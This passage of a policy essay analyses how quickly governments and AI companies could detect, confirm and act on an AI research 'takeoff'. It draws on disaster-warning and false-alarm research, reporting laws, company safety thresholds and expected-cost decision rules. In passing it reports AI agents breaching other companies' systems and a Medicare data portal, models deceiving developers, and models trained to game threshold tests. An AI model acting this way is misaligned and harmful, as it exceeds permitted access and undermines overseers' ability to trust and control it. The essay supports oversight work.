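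| Reporting | From 17 minutes to an hour and a half or more | About three hours to the sheriff and over four to the coordinator |
| Confirmation | Little sign of any | Little sign of any |
| Decision and transmission | Two and a half hours, nearly all of it decision | More than an hour from the firefighter's request |

Reporting took up most of the time in Kerr County because the forecasters' warning didn't reach any local official who was awake and in charge. Many phones received the 1:14 a.m. warning directly, but a sleeping family could easily miss it.

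The state's main inquiry looked mostly at the camp. Its 115-page report found serious failures in emergency planning there (Gainey, 2026, *Report heading to Texas leaders cites Camp Mystic emergency planning failures*). Lawmakers said they had already passed laws addressing all but one of the deficiencies it identified (Nogueras Ramos, 2026, *Texas lawmakers issue final Camp Mystic investigative report*). They have been slower to address the county's side of the problem. The state's emergency management chief has repeatedly asked them to require minimum training for local coordinators, but a bill to do so failed (Foxhall, 2026, *A year after deadly floods, Texas lawmakers haven't addressed training*).

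Two disasters are too few to show how often each component causes delay. In both, though, officials spent little of the time checking whether the threat was real. Officials in Valencia spent it on getting permission, settling the wording and showing courtesy to other officials. Earlier research on households might have suggested that checking would take longer, because people check with friends and neighbours before they leave.

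### The fear of causing panic

Basset's worry about a stampede is common among officials, and the evidence mostly contradicts it. The sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed five decades of research on floods, earthquakes and other disasters in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002) and concluded that people rarely lose control. Mileti and Sorensen treated panic as a myth in their 1990 review of warnings, except when people in a closed space face immediate death and can see that the exits won't let everyone out in time.

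The disbelief that researchers found in Denver in 1965 is much more typical. Most people who receive a warning need to be persuaded that it applies to them, and officials make this harder when they soften the message to keep people calm.

Basset was still right to worry about people moving in the wrong direction. Many of Valencia's victims died in garages or on the street, and a crowd of drivers on low roads could have led to more deaths. But a more specific instruction, such as "go upstairs now and leave the car", would have dealt with that danger without a delay, and Suárez's first draft was already close to that.

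The research covers physical danger, so it gives less assurance that people would stay calm about their money. A depositor who expects others to empty a bank has good reason to withdraw money first, which resembles the exception for blocked exits. If a government announced a possible takeoff, investors might rush to sell shares for similar reasons. This is a reason to tell financial regulators at the same time as everyone else who must act, but it would not justify keeping the evidence from the people who could pause a training run.

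Officials also delay because they fear a false alarm, which is a separate worry with better evidence behind it.

### When the threat compounds

An epidemic is a closer parallel to a takeoff than a flood, which rises and falls within days. In an epidemic, growth causes more growth, because each infected person infects others.

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on January 30, 2020. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's response, concluded in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021) that February 2020 was a lost month because too many countries waited to see what would happen when they could still have contained the virus. By then the threat had been detected and reported to every government, so most of that month was lost to confirming the warning and deciding how to respond.

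Pei, Kandula and Shaman estimated what such waiting cost in the United States in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020). They built a model of how the virus spread within and between counties and fitted it to reported cases, deaths and data on people's movements. Then they reran it with the same control measures one or two weeks earlier. These are the results from the version they released in May 2020:

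| When the measures began | Deaths by May 3, 2020 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| On the actual dates | about 65,300 | |
| One week earlier | about 29,400 | 55% |
| Two weeks earlier | about 11,300 | 83% |

The table, read from the bottom up, shows how many deaths each week of delay added. The first week added about 18,000, and the second added twice as many, about 36,000.

The estimate depends on some strong assumptions. The model moves the whole fall in transmission to an earlier date, which assumes that people would have stayed at home just as willingly when hardly anyone they knew was ill. It also covers only the period up to May 3, and some of the deaths it removes might have happened later in the year. The exact figures are uncertain, but because infections grow exponentially, each further day of delay would still add more deaths than the last even if the figures were well off.

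### The same six components for AI

Some of the components already have rough durations from 2026, which come from ordinary reviews and incidents and might shrink in an emergency.

| Component | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detection | Months, since measures of progress lag |
| Reporting | No deadline for evidence of acceleration; two to four months for one security breach |
| Confirmation | Nine and eleven weeks for METR's two reviews at Anthropic |
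| Decision | Unknown |
| Transmission | Probably hours, if the right people know each other |
| Implementation | About a week for OpenAI to cut the computing power of its Astra models by more than half |

Lawmakers have done more about reporting than about any other component. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

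Neither deadline applies to a finding that research is speeding up, because that is not an incident. Incidents under SB 53 include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A lab whose models had doubled the pace of its research without harming anyone would have nothing to report within 15 days. The closest requirement is a separate SB 53 rule that large developers send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company could mention acceleration there, but only if it had assessed it as such a risk.

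Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in the IFP report on pacing, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* They note that both laws require companies to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but neither requires any disclosure specific to automated research. They add that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into other companies' systems in July.

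Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on the risks of internal use, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to covering a takeoff, because it would require reports on internal models that have shown they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. However, the text that Fist and colleagues quote applies to a model that does this "when unprompted". Most of the acceleration that companies described in 2026 came from staff asking models to do research, so a company could argue that its models fell outside the definition unless Congress removed those two words.

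Reporting can be slow even after an incident has happened. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June 2026, and that the government did not hear of it until September. The delay was between two and four months, part of which may have passed before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done.

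The delay in the Medicare case was in reporting a security breach, which leaves access logs and has a victim who can complain. An acceleration of AI development inside a company has neither, so it might take longer to report, though it might take less time if the company wanted the government's help.

### What Washington did between June and December

The public responses to the warnings of 2026 give some idea of how long a government takes to decide about a takeoff, though nobody can measure it.

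Anthropic published its figures in June. That month, members of Congress introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, and the White House issued an order on AI innovation and security. Fist and colleagues link that order to a 30-day early access programme, which lets defenders use new models to fix software before attackers get access to those models. The FRONTIER Act followed in July. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28. On August 4, Representative Josh Gottheimer endorsed it and called for mandatory rules in his statement *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

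Politicians took different positions on AI that autumn. On September 14 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Trump announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence on October 4, according to the Washington Examiner. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. In early December Sanders called AI a national emergency.

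The first reactions took days or weeks, and after six months none of these steps had obliged a company to report acceleration or slow its research. That time should not all be counted as delay, because the June warning did not say that a takeoff had begun, some of the bills were probably in preparation before it, and a government may also act in secret. But in December the president and his critics still disagreed about whether there was a threat, which is the first question in the PADM. An official who received Larkfield's letter amid that disagreement could not assume that his superiors would go straight to choosing an action.

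### What three months cost

The price of a delay depends on when it falls. Take the tenfold rise in pace after full automation that Chan and colleagues consider possible, and suppose that the pace rises by the same percentage every month and reaches ten times its starting value after 18 months. Then after t months it is

pace(t) = 10^(t/18)

where 1 is the pace at the moment of full automation. The progress that happens during a delay from month a to month b is the area under this curve:

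∫ from a to b of 10^(t/18) dt = (18 / ln 10) × (10^(b/18) − 10^(a/18))

The factor in front is about 7.82. For a delay over the first three months, the bracket is 1.468 − 1, so the progress made during the delay equals about 3.7 months of progress at the initial pace. If the same delay starts a year later, the bracket is 6.813 − 4.642, and the progress equals about 17 months at the initial pace. If the pace stayed constant at 1, the integral would be b − a, and three months of progress would occur during the delay whenever it started.

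The smooth percentage growth is a simplification. In the equation that Chan and colleagues use, the pace rises slowly at first and more steeply towards the end. They average the estimates for three subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes the growth rate of software quality, g, proportional to A^0.39. It follows that g rises at a rate of 0.39 × g². With a first doubling of software quality in 4.5 months, the solution is

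pace(t) = 1 / (1 − t/19)

which reaches ten after about 17 months. The progress during a delay is then 19 × ln((19 − a)/(19 − b)).

| Three-month delay | Constant pace | Same percentage each month | Chan and colleagues' equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 3 | 3 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Months 12 to 15 | 3 | 17 | 10.6 |

The figures are in months of progress at the initial pace. The two accelerating versions give quite different figures for the later delay, but in both, the figure is several times that for the early delay. The second formula gives an infinite pace at month 19, which is impossible, and Chan and colleagues accept that such equations break down at the extremes.

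A delay at the very start of a takeoff does little more harm than it would if AI progressed at a constant pace. But an official who needs time to think is unlikely to know that a takeoff is just starting, because the months when delay does the least harm pass before it is detected and he is warned.

Suppose a company measures its progress every quarter and so takes three months to notice the change. It reports the result in two weeks, outsiders take two months to confirm it, the government takes one month to decide, and the company needs a week to carry out the order. The total is six and three quarter months. With the same percentage growth each month, 10.7 months of progress happen before the company has carried out the order. If the official allows two weeks for confirmation, with everything else unchanged, the total falls to five and a quarter months and the progress to 7.5 months, so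 acting six weeks sooner avoids more than three months of progress.

Cutting six weeks from any component of the delay brings the action forward by six weeks, and the weeks removed are the last ones, when takeoff is moving fastest. An official may as well start with whichever component is easiest to shorten. In Valencia, that would have been the rule about who could interrupt a meeting.

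## Setting the threshold for acting on incomplete evidence

Even officials who can act quickly have to decide how sure they need to be before they act. They may halt valuable work for nothing if they act on the first hint of a takeoff, but if they wait for proof, they may be too late to prevent most of the harm.

American weather forecasters face this choice whenever they consider issuing a tornado warning. About three in four of their warnings are false alarms. They could lower that share by waiting for clearer signs, but they would then miss more tornadoes. Many officials worry about what researchers call the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have sat through several false alarms ignore the next warning. If the effect is large, officials have a good reason to demand more evidence before issuing a warning.

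### Whether false alarms weaken later responses

Some of the evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from casualty records. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 using each area's false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were false alarms. Other things being equal, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. Casualty records can't show what people did, though, so the link to ignored warnings is an inference.

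For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by phone within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning in their county. Each additional percentage point in the county's false-alarm ratio lowered the odds that someone had taken protective action by about 2%, so the odds were about a third lower in a county with a ratio of 80% than in one with 60%. Only 11% of the households responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

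Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a warning, and people who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% agreed that it would make them second-guess future warnings.

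Two hurricanes in 1996 offer a test of how people respond to a warning after a false alarm. The governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations for Bertha and then Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports interviews with residents of two South Carolina towns less than two weeks after Fran. Of those interviewed, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran. Fran was the stronger storm, so the first false alarm may still have done some harm despite the increase. But few of those who planned to stay next time blamed false alarms, and most thought their homes were safe.

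LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) controlled the false-alarm rate in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. They used the road-salting game from their earlier experiment and added a computer aid that recommended when to salt. Between 53% and 68% of its recommendations were false alarms, depending on the group. People made worse decisions at both ends of this range, and lowering the rate slightly did not significantly affect whether they followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

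### Why the studies disagree

Some of these studies measured how many false alarms people had received, and others also measured how many people thought they had received. The actual and perceived numbers are barely related. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most of the areas. In the southeastern surveys, people guessed on average that 39% of warnings were false alarms, but the real figure was about 87%.

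It is odd that a false-alarm ratio people don't notice could change what they do, but perhaps their neighbours gradually react less to each siren and they copy them. Cause and effect could also be reversed in the finding about perceived false alarms, since someone who goes down to the cellar at every warning has more wasted trips to remember. These surveys tested neither explanation. Lim and colleagues also had few places with accurate warnings to compare, because about 30% of their participants lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been false.

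The cases also differ in whether people know why a warning turned out to be wrong. Bertha and Fran were real storms, and residents could watch on television as they missed the state. But after a tornado warning, nobody routinely tells the public that it was a false alarm or why. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then did not happen, and 35% described a warning without good cause. People's definitions did not predict whether they took protective action.

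*As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, 2026) concludes that false alarms generally do not make people less likely to respond if they understand the basis for the warning. The road-salting experiment gives this some support, because people given a forecast of a 30% chance of frost can tell in advance that most such nights will stay above freezing.

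After hundreds of people evacuated the Wellington coast in June 2026 and the sea did little damage, Eaves and colleagues pointed out that a precaution can look like an overreaction when it works. This would be a serious problem with AI, since a pause that prevented a takeoff would leave no takeoff to cite as justification. Eaves and colleagues recommend a public review after each event, similar to those California requires. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) also advises that openness can reduce scepticism and increase trust. A government AI institute could promise in advance to publish, within 60 days of any order to pause, what it knew, why it acted and what it learned.

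False alarms may also reduce trust in officials before they change anyone's behaviour. Dow found that only 6% to 8% of residents named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel. The residents could do without the governor because they had another good source, but an official who stopped believing the companies and evaluators that measure AI research would have no comparable alternative.

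The evidence justifies explaining any mistake quickly and adding something to the estimated harm of acting on a false warning, but it is too mixed to support a rule such as "never risk a second false alarm".

### AI's record of disputed warnings

Critics already accuse AI companies of crying wolf. Their usual first example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce convincing fake news, so it released smaller versions first and held back the full model until that November. It then reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but noted that it could not be aware of every threat.

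Opinion on the staged release was divided at the time. MIT Technology Review quotes Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, calling it a useful experiment in how to publish risky research. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model independently, objected that withholding it did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop people copying it.

A second example is the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was meant to give time to develop safety rules, and the letter did not predict a catastrophe within six months. No leading laboratory announced such a pause, and the six months passed without a catastrophe.

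Neither case is a false alarm in the forecasters' sense. A tornado warning covers a stated area and period, so anyone can check afterwards whether a tornado arrived. The GPT-2 announcement and the 2023 letter described dangers that might come at some point, so no date has passed that would prove them wrong or let their defenders count them as correct. A company that wants credit for accurate warnings has to say what it expects to see and by when.

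The closest recent parallel to GPT-2 is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder argues that this time there was real evidence, because the model had found thousands of security flaws in operating systems and browsers. Anthropic later released a version with safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus sees a routine of "scare, hype, release" and notes that several of Anthropic's leaders had worked on the GPT-2 announcement.

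The later release fits that description, but it also fits a sincere precaution, since a company worried about security flaws would withhold a model until it had safeguards. The flaws are better evidence than the sequence of events because they show that the model had a dangerous ability, whatever the company's reasons for publicising it.

The critics have a stronger case when the warning is of a takeoff. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, says that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement and that journalists repeat estimates of human extinction without asking for evidence. Jones is right that nobody has shown full recursive self-improvement, as Anthropic itself said in June. But he does not address the evidence that AI research is accelerating, such as METR's assessment in October. He also warns that repeated exaggeration leaves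 people unsure what to believe. This is plausible, but no study has measured a cry-wolf effect for AI.

People may also withhold some warnings. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. They expect others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if nothing happens. A company may profit from a dramatic warning, as Marcus suspects, while an engineer who works there keeps quiet to protect her reputation. An official could then receive too many warnings from companies and too few from their engineers.

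### Whether governments will act before visible harm

Some people expect governments to do nothing serious about AI until it has visibly hurt someone. The response to COVID-19 supports this view, since many countries lost a month by waiting in February 2020. If they are right, advocates should prepare plans for governments to use immediately after a disaster and expect little action before one.

Others point out that governments do act before disaster strikes. South Carolina ordered coastal residents to evacuate before Hurricane Bertha came ashore, and Wellington ordered people out before the waves arrived. California and New York passed laws on frontier AI before any AI catastrophe.

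These examples are weaker than they look. Coastal governments evacuate people ahead of a hurricane because of past hurricane deaths as well as a forecast, but an AI takeoff has no earlier victims. The state laws mostly require companies to publish and report, which burdens them far less than stopping research would.

Visible harm does not guarantee action either. Even after the Kerr County flood, Texas lawmakers did not require minimum training for local emergency coordinators.

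The Mythos case suggests that officials will sometimes act on a demonstration of a danger without waiting for harm. The White House's programme to give defenders early access to new models came within months of Anthropic's announcement about security flaws, and officials could see what the flaws might lead to without a disaster such as a wrecked power grid. Evaluators could seek a similar demonstration of accelerating research, for instance by letting officials watch AI systems complete in a week a project that took a human team three months. This would not prove that a takeoff had begun, but officials would find it harder to dismiss than a chart.

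A government that waits for visible harm from a takeoff may confirm the takeoff only when it is too late to prevent most of the harm. How much that matters depends on how likely a takeoff is, and on how much harm would come from acting on a false warning or waiting on a true one.

### A rule for acting or waiting

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a protective action costs 1 unit and that the harm from a takeoff would cost 20 units if none of it were prevented. Acting now would prevent 80% of the harm. Acting later would prevent 40%, because more progress happens during the same delay as research speeds up. Let p be the probability that the harm will happen if nobody acts.

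If the official acts now, he loses 1 unit for certain and has a chance p of losing 4 more, which is the 20% of the harm that acting doesn't prevent. If he never acts, he has a chance p of losing all 20.

Expected cost of acting now: 1 + 4p

Expected cost of never acting: 20p

Acting now has a lower expected cost than not acting when 1 + 4p < 20p, or when p is above 1/16 (6.25%). If he would learn nothing by waiting, acting later is worse than acting now, because it costs the same and prevents less, for an expected cost of 1 + 12p. He should therefore act now if p is above 6.25%, and otherwise not at all.

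Waiting is more attractive if it reveals whether the threat is real, because the official then acts only if it is. But he has to accept 60% of the harm, or 12 units.

Expected cost of waiting and then deciding: p × (1 + 12) = 13p

Acting now has the lower expected loss when 1 + 4p < 13p, which is true when p is above 1/9, or about 11.1%. Real evidence usually settles a question only partly, so the threshold is between 6.25% and 11.1%.

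If acting later would prevent 70% of the harm instead of 40%, and the other numbers stayed the same, 6 units of harm would remain and the expected loss from waiting would be 7p. Acting now would then have the lower expected loss only if p is above 1/3, or about 33%.

| Probability of harm | Act now | Never act | Wait for the truth, later action prevents 40% | Wait for the truth, later action prevents 70% |
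|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 8% | 1.32 | 1.60 | 1.04 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 1.80 | 4.00 | 2.60 | 1.40 |

At 20%, the official should act at once if waiting would halve the protection, but wait if most of it would still be available later. He therefore needs to ask what he will know at the end of any delay and how much the action will still achieve by then.

Larkfield's letter is an easy case because the institute can repeat the company's test by October 29, and the training run does not start until November 22. A delay ordered after the test would protect people just as well as one ordered before it, so the official should wait for the result even if he is very worried. If the result were due in January, he would have to decide without it.

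A false alarm can also make people take the next warning less seriously. Suppose this adds 0.5 units to the cost of acting when there is no threat. Acting now then costs 1 + 4p + 0.5(1 − p), and the threshold when waiting reveals the truth rises from 11.1% to 15.8%. That increase is noticeable, but it would not justify waiting for near certainty. An official who fears for his career may privately add a much larger amount, although society doesn't bear that cost.

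Waiting for visible harm has the opposite effect. If the truth becomes known too late to prevent any harm, learning it has no value, and the threshold falls back to 6.25%.

The rule doesn't supply the numbers. Someone who expects a pause to delay important medical treatments will put its cost well above 1, and someone who fears human extinction will put the harm far above 20. They could agree on the probability of a takeoff and still choose different thresholds. Writing the numbers down at least shows them what they disagree about.

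### The companies' own thresholds

The GPT-2 and Mythos cases were about when to release a model, but a takeoff could happen without any release. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, relays an Axios report that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt whether it would be safe to release their strongest in-house models. One option under debate was to keep future models for internal use. That would keep them away from criminals, but the company could still use them to speed up AI research, so a threshold for a takeoff has to cover what a company does with its own models.

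The three leading American developers have such thresholds in their safety policies. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, commits the company to publishing regular risk reports and separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "high" level if it helps every OpenAI researcher, relative to how they worked in 2024, as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It reaches "critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be that, for several months, improvements as large as a new generation of models take a fifth of the time they took in 2024.

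The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets two thresholds for AI that contributes to AI development. The first is AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The second is AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

| Company | What it measures | What follows | Could an outsider confirm it? |
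|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether overall progress has doubled in pace | The company assesses the danger in a published risk report | Only with months of access to internal data |
| OpenAI, high | How much AI helps its researchers | Stronger security | Hardly, since it rests on a comparison with 2024 |
| OpenAI, critical | Full automation, or a new generation in a fifth of the time | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Partly, if outsiders can see unreleased models |
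| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Whether AI has made progress substantially faster | Stronger security and a safety review | Not clearly, since "substantially" has no number |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Whether AI can replace a research team | Stricter security and a safety review, including before large-scale internal use | Yes in principle, by giving AI a team's work |

At all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI has an internal safety group that advises its leadership, with oversight from a board committee, and Google relies on internal review councils. Outsiders may advise, but none of the policies gives them the final decision.

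Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone had made progress 1.8 times as fast, just short of a doubling. But METR would not have been surprised if the overall speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times, which would put AI's effect anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6 times. An evaluator who had spent eleven weeks inside the company could not have said with confidence whether AI had doubled the pace of progress.

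OpenAI's critical level has the clearest consequence, but one of its two signs comes late. If research ran at five times its 2024 pace for three months before the company declared the threshold crossed, those three months would have produced 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The other sign, an AI research scientist better than any human, could come earlier but requires more judgement.

Outsiders could most easily confirm a threshold based on a test they can run themselves, such as Larkfield's score of 80% on a fixed set of tasks. But a company could train its models to do well on such a test, and the score might be a poor measure of the pace of research as a whole. A sensible policy would combine the test with a broader measure and let either one trigger an outside investigation. Companies can also change their thresholds, as Anthropic had done with two of its thresholds by August 2026,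 so an evaluator should keep the old wording and report results against both versions.

### One threshold or several

American forecasters issue a tornado watch before they issue a warning. A watch means that conditions could produce tornadoes, and people should review their plans and stay alert. A warning means that someone has seen a tornado or that radar suggests one, and people should take shelter.

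The decision rule shows why two levels of response can work better than one. Suppose officials and companies can prepare by placing evaluators inside the companies, testing how to stop a training run and agreeing on who can order a stop. This preparation costs 0.1 units and raises the share of harm that later action would prevent from 40% to 70%. If waiting reveals whether the warning is correct, preparing first and then deciding has an expected cost of 0.1 + 7p.

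This has a lower expected loss than waiting unprepared (13p) when p is above about 1.7%. It has a lower expected loss than acting now (1 + 4p) when p is below 30%.

| Probability of harm | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.7% | Carry on as usual |
| 1.7% to 30% | Watch: prepare and keep testing |
| Above 30% | Warning: act now |

With a single threshold at 11.1%, an official who puts the probability at 10% would do nothing, while one who puts it at 12% would take full action. Two levels give both officials something useful to do. A mistaken watch also wastes only a tenth as much as a mistaken action and should be easier to explain afterwards.

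Graded alerts fail if the levels aren't tied to actions. In Valencia, the highest weather warning came more than twelve hours before the first alert to phones. For AI, each level should have defined evidence that triggers it and named people who must then act. A watch might begin when one company measures a doubling in the pace of its research. A warning might require a second company or an outside evaluator to find the same change, and would start the delay the companies had already agreed to.

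Under a watch, officials could also prepare for months, tell the public that they were taking the matter seriously and never reach a decision. The figures in the table assume that waiting eventually reveals the truth, but a watch that produces no new evidence does not meet that assumption. A watch should therefore expire after a fixed period, such as 60 days. If the tests are still inconclusive by then and more waiting is unlikely to help, the official should return to the rule for cases where waiting provides no new information, and act if he still puts the probability of harm above 6.25%.
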